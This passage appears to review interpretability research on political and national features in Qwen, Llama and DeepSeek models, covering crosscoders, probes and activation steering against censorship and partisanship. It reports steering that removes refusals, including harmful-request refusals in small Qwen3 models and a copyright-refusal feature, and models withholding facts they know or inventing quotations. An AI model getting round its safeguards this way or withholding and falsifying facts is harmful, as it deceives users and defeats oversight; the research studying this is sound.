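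Features in the shared part of the dictionary seem to correspond across the two models. The researchers used another method to find a direction that made Llama flatter the user, then identified the ten shared features closest to it. When they combined the Qwen directions of those features and steered Qwen with the result, it flattered the user too.

### The exclusivity score

A feature can end up in the part of the crosscoder reserved for Qwen even though Llama has an equivalent. To check for this, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used it to translate a feature's direction, then steered each model with its own version on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity, so a score of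 5 means steering changed the two models in unrelated ways.

The features from the reserved parts scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder, and all the national features that the researchers highlight scored 5. But Llama features for hiking trails and winter storms also scored 5, as did Qwen features for leap years and for Django, a tool for building websites. Llama wrote about island resorts when the researchers amplified a feature for floating islands. When they steered Qwen with the translated direction, it repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen can write about islands, so the translation probably failed.

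A score of 5 is therefore weak evidence that only one model has a concept or behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the narrower claim that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, though even this depends on the quality of the map.

### From 13,106 candidates to five features

Claude Opus 4.1 labelled each feature based on the ten passages where it was most active. The researchers considered a label reliable if Claude could use it to tell these passages from ten random ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Claude then flagged features that might relate to harmful content or behaviour. The table shows what happened to the candidates in one run.

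| Stage | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active, with a reliable label | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Highlighted for political or national content | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

Most of the flagged features concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and similar subjects. Several of these subjects appeared in both models' reserved parts, even though the models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most "exclusive" features capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates to test further.

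The flagging may have influenced which national narratives the researchers found. Claude's task was to flag harmful features, and its instructions listed censorship and prejudice as examples. A feature for censored Chinese topics fits that description well, but Claude might not have flagged a feature for a flattering view of American alliances, and the researchers could then have missed it among thousands of others.

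They also had a good idea of what they would find. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, says they compared Qwen with Llama because of earlier evidence that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the party. The search was unsupervised in that nobody gave the crosscoder a list of topics, but the researchers chose the models and picked out the features with a hypothesis in mind.

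A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, gave a better example of an unexpected discovery, an OpenAI feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. With this feature suppressed, the model stopped refusing a request for Taylor Swift lyrics and made some up.

### Steered answers about China

Steering the CCP feature clearly changed Qwen's answers. The table summarises Jiralerspong and Bricken's published examples, with the steering strength in brackets.

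| Question | Ordinary answer | Feature suppressed | Feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance of 4 June 1989 | Refusal | Largely peaceful protests, military force, reports of civilian casualties (−1.5) | Government policies aimed at stability and unity (+2.0) |
| Democracy in Hong Kong | Official position, with praise for "one country, two systems" | Limits on who can stand for election, prosecution of critics (−0.5) | Official position, with praise for the security law (+1.5) |
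| Uyghurs in Xinjiang | Economic development and security, then allegations of abuse and China's denial | More detail on detention, surveillance and forced labour (−0.5) | Denial of abuses and a warning against foreign interference (+1.0) |
| Status of Taiwan | China's claim alongside Taiwan's self-government | Much the same, with slightly different wording (−0.5) | "Inalienable part of China" (+0.5) |

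The Hong Kong answers show that the feature influences more than refusals. Without steering, Qwen answered the question, but in the government's terms. Suppressing the feature changed the content of the answer. On Taiwan, the unsteered answer included the false claim that no country officially recognises it as a sovereign state, when about a dozen do. With the feature suppressed, recognition was correctly described as not universal. The Taiwan example has a different feature label from the other three, so it may come from another training run.

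These are selected examples, and the strengths range from −0.5 to −1.5 for suppression and from +0.5 to +2.0 for amplification. A user who wanted to remove censorship this way would not know in advance which strength to choose.

Qwen's reserved part also contained narrower features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad. Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified each of them while asking "What's on your mind?", a question unrelated to China. With the Hong Kong feature at +1.5, Qwen described itself as "loyal to the country and the people". At +3.0 it switched to Chinese and marked the 25th anniversary of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region. With the Taiwan feature at +3.0, it wrote "I am the only legitimate government of China". The lending feature made it praise the Belt and Road Initiative. Suppressing these features had no interpretable effect.

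Jiralerspong and Bricken count the CCP feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as a replication, but it is only partly independent. DeepSeek built this model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek R1, so the two chat models share their pre-training. The features could therefore come from the pre-training text, but both companies also work under the same Chinese rules, and the researchers make no claim about where the features come from.

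Suppression did not always improve the DeepSeek model's answers. When asked whether China is concealing ecological catastrophes, the model normally denied any concealment. With suppression at −3.0, it wrote that China "has indeed been concealing ecological catastrophes", gave no example, and added that the concealment was not intentional. The steered answer contradicts the government but is no better supported than the original.

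### Steered answers about the United States

When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the American feature at +0.5, it ranked the United States first in areas including economic power, military power, innovation and human rights, though it still mentioned that other countries excel. With a similar setting, its answer to a question about the United States included the phrase "a beacon of hope and opportunity" but also criticized inequality and military interventions.

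To check that the feature was not for national pride in general, the researchers asked Llama to describe other countries. With the feature at +4.0, Llama described the United States when asked to describe China. It did the same when asked about India at +10 and Italy at +5, and the answer about Italy broke down into repetitions of the word "military". The CCP feature passed a similar test. When the researchers amplified it and asked about controversies in other countries, the model began to write about the Communist Party.

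These tests show that the features are tied to particular countries, but not that they are specifically about superiority or propaganda. A general feature for the United States could also turn a question about Italy into an answer about America. A strength of 10 is also ten times the highest level that occurred naturally, far outside the model's ordinary operation.

### Thirty prompts and a judge

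Jiralerspong and Bricken also measured the effects more systematically, with 30 questions for each feature. The Chinese set asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, the Dalai Lama and the origins of the coronavirus, and the strengths ran from −4 to +4 in steps of 0.5. The American set included "Is the United States the greatest country in the world?" and "Describe the United States of America", with strengths from −10 to +10. Claude Opus 4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with the narrative and for coherence, meaning clarity and quality. (The version number in the appendix is that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.)

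Amplifying the CCP feature in Qwen raised the average alignment score, and suppressing it lowered the score. Coherence stayed high at the steering strengths that changed the answers. Results for the DeepSeek model were similar. In Llama, amplifying the American feature steadily raised the score for exceptionalism, again with high coherence. The breakdown in the answer about Italy suggests that coherence may depend on the question. Strong steering towards the United States does less damage when the question is already about the United States.

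Suppressing the American feature had no notable effect, so the evidence for Llama is considerably weaker than the evidence for Qwen. Suppressing the Chinese feature changed Qwen's answers, so that feature, or something close to it, probably contributes to what Qwen ordinarily writes. Amplifying the American feature shows only that it can make Llama assert American superiority. Llama's ordinary answers in the published examples are fairly balanced, so suppression may have had little to remove. Anthropic describes the feature as controlling Llama's tendency to assert American superiority, but the experiment does not establish that Llama has this tendency without steering.

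The researchers also report that each feature had almost no effect in the other model. Llama's alignment score barely changed, and Qwen's score for American exceptionalism stayed at 20 per cent, the minimum, because a rating of 1 out of 5 converts to 20 per cent. They do not specify which direction they added for this comparison. If they used the crosscoder's direction for the other model, adding it would change nothing, because that direction is zero for a reserved feature. If they used the linear map, the result depends on a translation that appears to have failed even for floating islands.

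Another problem is that the Chinese test's scale has no rating for answers that are unfair to China. A 1 means that the answer discusses sensitive topics openly and may criticise the government, a 3 covers smooth refusals, and a 5 is obvious propaganda, so a fair account and a hostile one could both receive a 1. Unlike the American test, the Chinese test did not include a rating for factual accuracy. A falling score is therefore good evidence that Qwen's answers became less favourable to the Chinese government, but it can't show that they became accurate or neutral.

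### How reliably the features reappear

Training a crosscoder involves randomness, so a second run may produce a different dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders and one ordinary crosscoder on Qwen and Llama. Of the dedicated crosscoders, one reserved 1 per cent of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3 per cent, and three reserved 5 per cent, each starting from different random values.

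| Feature | Ordinary | 1% | 3% | 5%, run 1 | 5%, run 2 | 5%, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese lending ("debt trap") | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The CCP feature appeared in all five dedicated crosscoders, and the American feature in four of them. The ordinary crosscoder also had a version of the CCP feature, but 1,897 other features ranked higher for exclusivity, so a researcher who checked only the top-ranked features would have missed it.

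These counts depend on how similar two features must be to count as the same. In one run, the label for the CCP feature covers human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China. In another, it covers authoritarian governments generally, and communist ones in particular. In the 3 per cent version, it covers the governments of both China and North Korea. The American feature varies too, from text that compares the United States favourably with other developed countries to persuasive language about American politics. All five runs used the same two models, so the counts measure how reliably the method finds such features in these two models, not how common the features are in others.

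### Does the feature represent a stance or a topic?

The published labels for the CCP feature all describe subjects rather than agreement with the party. Critics of the government write about some of these subjects, such as the persecution of activists, more than its supporters do. Jiralerspong and Bricken named the feature "CCP alignment" because of what happened when they steered with it. Similarly, the lending feature's label refers to concerns about "debt trap diplomacy", a criticism of China, but amplifying the feature made Qwen praise Chinese investment.

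One explanation is that these directions represent politically sensitive Chinese subjects, and that Qwen has learned to write about such subjects in official wording. Amplifying one of these directions would make Qwen treat almost any question as sensitive and answer it in that wording. Suppressing one would make Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square as an ordinary history question. This would explain the results in Qwen without a separate feature for agreement with the party.

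It would also change how to read the comparison with Llama. If the translated direction steered Llama toward the subject of Chinese politics, Llama might produce criticism of Beijing, which the judge would give the lowest alignment score. The low score would then reflect how Llama writes about the subject, even if both models represented it in the same way.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can be a poor guide to what the feature does. In Qwen3-1.7B, they examined a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for passages in which a model points out that it is only an AI. Without steering, disclaimers appeared in 87.5 per cent of the answers to questions about the model's identity. Amplifying the feature made the model write more like a contemplative philosopher,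 and at the highest strength the disclaimers disappeared, although the label implies that they should have become more common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw a similar change of voice in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which began to write as "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore recommend testing each feature at many strengths and comparing it with random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. Jiralerspong and Bricken varied the strength but report no such comparison. It probably wouldn't overturn their main result for Qwen, because a random direction is unlikely to produce fluent praise for the National Security Law. It would be more useful for suppression, because many kinds of disturbance might break a refusal. If so, the answer about 1989 would be little evidence about this particular direction.

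Researchers could separate topic from stance by checking whether the feature is more active on passages that praise a Chinese policy than on passages that condemn it. If it is equally active on both, it represents the topic. They could also ablate the feature instead of pushing it below zero, to see whether Qwen still refuses.

### Similar work and larger models

No other team appears to have repeated the search for national narratives, although several have used the method. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 36 dedicated crosscoders with 12 ordinary ones to study how a model learned to use tools. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for several language models and contrasts it with earlier methods that cannot fit a new model to an existing dictionary. An auditor with such a dictionary could look up the same political feature in each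 new release instead of searching for it again.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for information that a censored model has but may not disclose. When the prompt asked how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests, a feature for distributing leaflets became active. The text used to label the features excluded sensitive Chinese topics, so the label could not have come from passages about Falun Gong. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model had relevant knowledge. That would help to explain why Qwen could describe the events of 1989 once steering stopped it from refusing.

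The models with national features have about 8 billion parameters each and were well behind the leading models by December 2026. Anthropic stated in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. Outsiders cannot apply it to closed models because it needs the activations of both models being compared. For open-weight models, much of the work is labelling the features, which took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment.

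Size alone does not rule out this approach. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained sparse autoencoders on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, though steering the model took some new insights, according to the company's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected 3 billion activations overnight from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, trained a sparse autoencoder on them, and used the features to steer the model's written reasoning as it appeared.

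Kimi would be a good model to search for political features, which Goodfire's post on it does not discuss. In the American government's tests, Kimi's answers agreed with far more of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English. If Kimi has a feature like Qwen's, researchers could check whether the feature is more active in Chinese and whether suppressing it narrows the gap between the two languages. The experiments on Qwen and Llama don't settle this, because the text used for the crosscoder and the published test questions were mostly in English.

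## Other internal interventions on censorship and partisanship

A crosscoder is one way to find a direction that affects a model's political answers. Another is to collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as questions that China censors and questions that it doesn't, and look for the direction that best separates the model's activations on the two sets. Several teams have done this for censorship in Chinese models and for partisan stances in Meta's Llama. Changing these directions often changes the answers, as it did for Jiralerspong and Bricken, but there is much less evidence that the new answers are accurate or balanced.

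### Recognising a sensitive question

The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations which of two groups a text belongs to. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on nine open-weight models from five developers, using 24 questions on subjects that China censors, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and 24 comparison questions. The probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer Frank checked.

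That result is almost no evidence about censorship. A straight line in a plane can split three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. A flat surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions can do the same for up to 4,097 points, so a probe can almost always separate 48 questions. Probes on Qwen3-8B also separated food from technology perfectly, and they still succeeded when Frank assigned the labels at random.

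A harder test is to train a probe on five sensitive subjects and have it classify questions about a sixth. At the best layer of each model, the probes were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random labels. The models must therefore represent something that the sensitive subjects share, but this may simply be their connection to China. The comparison questions had nothing to do with the Communist Party, so a probe that only detected mentions of China could have done well. The probe scored 98 per cent on Phi-4-mini, although Microsoft had no obvious reason to train that model to treat these subjects as forbidden.

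The models' answers differed far more than their probe scores. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78 per cent of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They found none in the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, 88 per cent of which were accurate. Phi-4-mini gave mostly evasive answers. Frank concludes that nearly all models detect a sensitive subject, and that post-training determines how they respond to it.

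Frank's clearest example is 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B. Probes on the model could identify sensitive questions, yet it refused none of them in English and 6 per cent in Chinese. Bladon and Bent found that Yi was the only one of their four Chinese models that post-training did not move towards China. But a count of refusals does not measure state-aligned framing, and Frank reports no framing score for Yi. Frank also did not compare base models' answers with those of their chat versions, so the role of post-training is an inference.

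### Pushing against the political direction

Frank then tried to remove the political direction from four models while they answered. Frank reports that GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and the small DeepSeek model answered without censorship, but the human coding of their answers shows a weaker effect. For comparison, Frank also removed a "safety" direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

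| Type of answer | No change to the model | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Made up or wrong | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the political direction produced only two more accurate answers out of 32. If partly factual answers are included, the total rose from 20 to 24, but removing the safety direction raised it to 25. Before any intervention, the three models refused only 4 to 10 per cent of a larger set of political questions, so there was little refusal to remove. Frank's other results show how unreliable small samples are. Kimi K2 censored questions about China 88 percentage points more often than parallel questions about Western events in a test with eight prompts, but only 9 points more often in a test with 32.

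The fourth model was Qwen3-8B, in which Jiralerspong and Bricken found their CCP feature. It stopped refusing but began to describe the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism. Of 96 answers, 39 per cent described the wrong event, 20 per cent gave the wrong date and 1 per cent were accurate. Frank puts the share with a wrong event or date at 72 per cent, which fits these figures only if it also includes generic answers that strayed from the topic. Frank attributes the errors to this direction carrying the model's knowledge of the subject as well as its tendency to censor it.

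When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the CCP feature in the same model, it gave a largely accurate account of 4 June 1989. One possible reason for the difference is that Frank's direction is the average difference between questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and other questions, so it probably contains a lot of information about China itself. A single feature from a sparse dictionary may be narrower. Another possible reason is that Frank subtracted between two and 20 times the amount of the direction present in Qwen, which reverses the direction instead of removing it. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not score the Chinese answers for accuracy, so their method may also produce invented events.

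Frank tested directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, as a comparison that their experiment lacked. These changed Qwen's refusal rate of 23.6 per cent by at most 2.8 points. A political direction based on eight subjects lowered the rate to about 18 per cent, while one based on Tiananmen alone removed almost all refusals about Tiananmen. The effect therefore depends on the direction, but the general direction for censored subjects was fairly weak.

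Frank also applied Qwen's political direction to GLM-4-9B and found no clear effect. He takes this as evidence that each developer's censorship takes a different form inside the model. But a direction copied between separately trained models would probably fail even if the censorship took the same form in both, unless the researcher first translated it, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with their linear map.

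### Facts that models usually withhold

*Detection Is Cheap* infers from altered models that the suppressed knowledge is still there. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* provides stronger evidence, because even unaltered models sometimes stated the facts. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 censored subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They favoured questions that Qwen3-32B usually got wrong but sometimes got right, so the error rates do not describe Qwen's answers in general.

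Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly gave 26 per cent of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, it gave 73 per cent. The examples did not contain the facts, so the model must already have learned them. However, the examples may not have needed to be about honesty. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because many kinds of further training weaken the censorship. No method removed all the false answers.

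When the researchers presented the models' own answers to them as another model's, the models could also judge whether those answers were truthful almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini could. Ignorance therefore cannot explain most of the false answers.

Internal methods were less useful here than they were for Jiralerspong and Bricken. Steering towards honesty was not among the most effective techniques. The researchers also do not consider sparse autoencoders effective for this purpose, because most features, unlike the one for distributing leaflets, only reflected words already in the text.

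A model trained on a censored model's answers does not always become censored too. Semafor reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about something else. DeepSeek's model wrote that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model wrote that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it built the new one for financial work, so the training data may have included few political answers.

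Similarly, in the 90-question study, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 produced far fewer falsehoods than R1 itself. Yet Jiralerspong and Bricken found a CCP feature in a model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen base model on R1's reasoning. The model being trained may matter more than the one that supplies the answers. This would also fit Ito and Takaguchi's finding that Japanese models built on Qwen refused more Chinese political questions than those built on Llama. Researchers could test this by training a Chinese and a Western base model on the same answers.

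### Steering away from refusal

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) looked for a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers and pushed three Qwen3 models away from refusing. They tested the models on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse. The refusal figures for the political questions include evasions and state-aligned answers, which the judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also counted as refusals.

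| Model | Political questions refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92 → 24 | 99 → 99 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81 → 35 | 98 → 78 |
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 89 → 33 | 99 → 55 |

Steering reduced political refusals in all three models, but the small ones also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that small models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way, while a large one can represent them separately. The large model's better result is less secure than it looks, because it comes from the best of eight versions of the method. The other seven lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests to between 81 and 92 per cent.

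The large model's score also fell from 77 to 68 per cent on an engineering test and from 73 to 70 on a philosophy test, while its results in mathematics, health and coding barely changed. The researchers did not measure whether the new political answers were true. This is a serious gap, because an answer that confused Tiananmen Square with Pearl Harbor, as Qwen3-8B did in Frank's experiment, would presumably count as a success.

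Pushing in the opposite direction made the large model refuse more political questions of every kind, including those about the president of the European Commission and Britain's health service. Its refusal rate for world politics rose from 25 per cent to as much as 72 per cent before the model became unusable for other purposes. This direction seems to represent refusal to discuss politics rather than agreement with Beijing, whereas the CCP feature also changed the content of answers that Qwen already gave.

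### A partisan direction in Llama

The most detailed experiments on partisan stances use Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on the chat model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the United States Congress. At layer 18 of 32, a single direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time, partly because many tweets contain no political content.

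Frank's objection to small samples does not apply here, because there are far more tweets than dimensions and the AUC was still 0.935 on tweets the probe had not seen. But if the same politicians wrote tweets in both the training and test data, the probe may partly have learned their individual habits.

Tam then steered the model along this direction on 150 sentence openings and questions. The table summarises the five main published examples. "Packing" the Supreme Court means adding judges to it, an idea associated with Democrats.

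| Opening | Partisan direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Worse care, less freedom for doctors | Fairer and more effective care | "A nightmare for taxpayers" |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Gains for workers, possible job losses | Long-term benefits for workers | Higher costs for families |
| Repealing Obamacare would | A public health crisis | "Reckless", with devastating consequences | Higher costs for people who are already ill |
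| Packing the Supreme Court would be | "A disaster for American democracy" | A "grave threat" to democracy | "A power grab by Trump", though more judges would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | A champion of the working class | "The radical left" |

Only three of these five examples fit Tam's description of the changes as systematic and predictable. On Obamacare, steering in either direction produced arguments against repeal. On the Supreme Court, steering left produced the usual conservative objection, and steering right produced an attack on Trump. Tam quotes outputs without scoring them and does not report how many of the 150 changed sides. In a later paper, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect.

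Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text either. The text was conservative on Medicare and the Supreme Court, liberal on Obamacare, and fairly neutral on the other two. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. Tam also considers whether a general left-wing lean is spread through the model's parameters, but that would not explain the conservative results.

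Some outputs contained invented quotations. When pushed right, the model claimed that the Republican congressman Mo Brooks had said Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20 to 30 per cent. When pushed left, it claimed that Barack Obama had condemned court-packing at a fundraiser. Tam could not find either statement, and considers this the most worrying effect because readers may trust a claim more when it has a named source.

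It is unclear how much of this comes from steering. With the direction removed, the model still invented a newspaper byline for its text on the Supreme Court, and many outputs read like fragments of web articles, even when the topic was which car to buy. A chat model normally writes like that only when its input lacks the usual markers of a conversation. Given such input, it might invent quotations without any steering, and Tam does not report how often the unsteered model does so.

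The direction also changed the model's answers to some questions with no explicit political content. When asked about the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear political shift.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) independently tested the basic finding in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They examined three open models, including Llama 2, and probed attention heads, the small components that carry information from one token to another, instead of a layer's whole activation. They measured politics using legislators' voting records instead of tweets. They also found that political perspective corresponds to directions in the model, with similar perspectives closer together. Because the models, components and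 measure of politics all differed from Tam's, the existence of such directions is much better established than their exact effects. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method to steer models between liberal and conservative positions in several languages.

Other work suggests why a single direction gives uneven results. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, argues that one left-right axis can mix up different political concepts, and uses several dimensions instead. *IDEEA* (2026) chooses a different steering direction for each input, because a fixed one averages away distinctions in the activations. It reports better results than fixed directions on several tasks, including political steering. Tam's mixed results would be expected if the direction that matters for healthcare differs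 from the one for the courts.

### Llama before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared a chat model with its base model. Tam gave each model 84 openings on political and other subjects and measured how far its activations lay along the partisan direction, with positive scores on the Republican side. The chat model's scores covered a narrower range (−0.01 to 0.39) than the base model's (−0.50 to 1.25). The models also wrote different text. For example, the base model completed "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", while the chat model introduced a list of events and controversies.

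The narrower range is weaker evidence than the texts because Tam learned the direction from the chat model, and the base model may represent partisanship along a somewhat different one. Tam accepts that the base model's scores cannot be read as left or right. Even the chat model's scores are hard to interpret. They averaged 0.17, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.08), although Tam describes the texts as balanced. The "partisan" direction partly measures style, since the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 openings was a feature for formal, structured writing, which was more common in Republican tweets.

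Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy. On the openings, these features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the chat model. The result does not cover the answers that followed, and a feature for attacks on Biden was unlikely to respond to "Abortion access in America should be". The same features were active when the chat model was given partisan tweets, so post-training had not deleted them.

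To test whether the features still affect the text, Tam steered both models on 12 of the openings. With the anti-Biden feature amplified, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model described their aims neutrally. When steered towards progressive advocacy on abortion, the base model wrote that access should be "a right, not a privilege", but its unsteered text began with the same words. Tam reports that the partisan scores shifted by the same amount in both models, but this would happen whatever the models wrote, because adding a fixed vector to an activation moves its score by a fixed amount. For the effect on the texts, Tam again provides only quotations as evidence.

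Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. The probes support the first claim well, since they found a strong partisan direction in the chat model. That direction is not a sign of bias, because a model needs to represent the difference between the parties to discuss American politics. The second claim is too strong, because steering along the partisan direction changed the same chat model's text in *The Amplifying Mirror*. The connection may be weaker than in the base model, or it may depend on whether the prompt is formatted as a conversation. Either would fit the view that post-training selects among the ways of describing a subject that the model learned in pre-training.

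### Labels that mislead and effects that spread

A direction that predicts something well may not control it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the best probe on a Llama model classified social norms with 78.5 per cent accuracy, but steering based on such probes did not shift the answers as intended. Tam's AUC of 0.945 also measures prediction, so it is little evidence of how well steering works.

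A feature's label can also be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strongly amplifying a disclaimer feature made disclaimers disappear. They also found that features can interact. Suppressing any one of three features in Qwen3-1.7B did not harm its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at once, some answers were still grammatical but had lost their content, with placeholders where the ingredients should be. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations equally. They add that common automatic checks detected no breakdown in some answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. An auditor who removed several political features at once could easily miss such damage.

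Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) provided early evidence that steering a feature for one political issue can also change a model's answers on another. It tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering within a moderate range of strengths left general knowledge largely intact, but the model's scores dropped sharply outside that range. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion from one end of the range to the other raised the share of anti-abortion answers by about 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

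A feature labelled "political neutrality" raised anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent. Anthropic reads 50 per cent as neutrality, but a model that chose at random would get the same score. More encouragingly, features for impartiality and multiple perspectives reduced social biases, such as age and disability bias, on a standard test.

Later studies confirm that side effects are common. In *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024), a feature that made Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests also made it refuse safe ones and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pre-trained models, but after fine-tuning it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, which an overall bias score did not show. An audit of political steering could miss a similar problem if it counted fewer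 biased answers as an improvement without checking what replaced them.

Researchers can predict some side effects before they steer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affected others, across 67 behaviours and three open-weight models. The effects were often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A might change B even when steering B did not change A. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour they steered, and its direction was largely predictable from the unsteered model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, statistics calculated before steering helped to pick features that disturbed other features less, but did not help to pick features whose effects were more consistent across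 texts. The most useful statistics differed between models, so each new model would need its own tests.

### Changing a stance by prompt alone

Prompting is a natural benchmark for steering because it needs no access to a model's parameters. Anthropic's preliminary tests in 2024 found that prompts shifted answers on abortion and immigration about as strongly and precisely as steering features did. *Mind the coherence gap* compares prompting with a steering tool from Goodfire and finds that the steered text tended to lose coherence. In the 90-question study, prompts that included examples of truthful answers on unrelated subjects were among the most effective ways to obtain withheld facts. They also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

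Prompting also has limits. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) prompted models towards the left or the right, then asked them yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model in the system prompt to act as a left-wing or right-wing adviser had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, but clearly shifted GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Adding a list of positions on nine issues to the system prompt helped little. Putting political questions with sample answers in the user's message worked better, especially in larger and newer models and on economic questions.

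These results partly reflect the questionnaire, which measures freedom. One item asks whether all voluntary sports should be legal however violent they are, which does not divide left from right very clearly. When the researchers reversed the questions, most models shifted in unexpected ways, so some of the apparent change in stance may have come from models becoming more or less likely to answer "yes".

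Both methods seem better at adding a stance than at removing one. Salnikov and colleagues' models took on a Chinese patriot's view far more readily than an unbiased one, the American feature in Llama had a clear effect only when amplified, and removing Tam's partisan direction often left a lean. The main exceptions are suppressing the CCP feature in Qwen and asking for neutrality in Westwood and colleagues' survey. In both cases the original answers had a clear lean, so there was more to remove.

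## What neutral could mean on a contested question

To remove a political stance from a model, a developer needs some idea of what should replace it. Measuring bias also requires a reference answer, called a neutral baseline, because bias is a departure from that answer. Choi and colleagues complain that many studies of national bias never specify a baseline. The studies that specify one differ in their choice, and the same answer can be neutral by one baseline and biased by another.

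### Seven definitions

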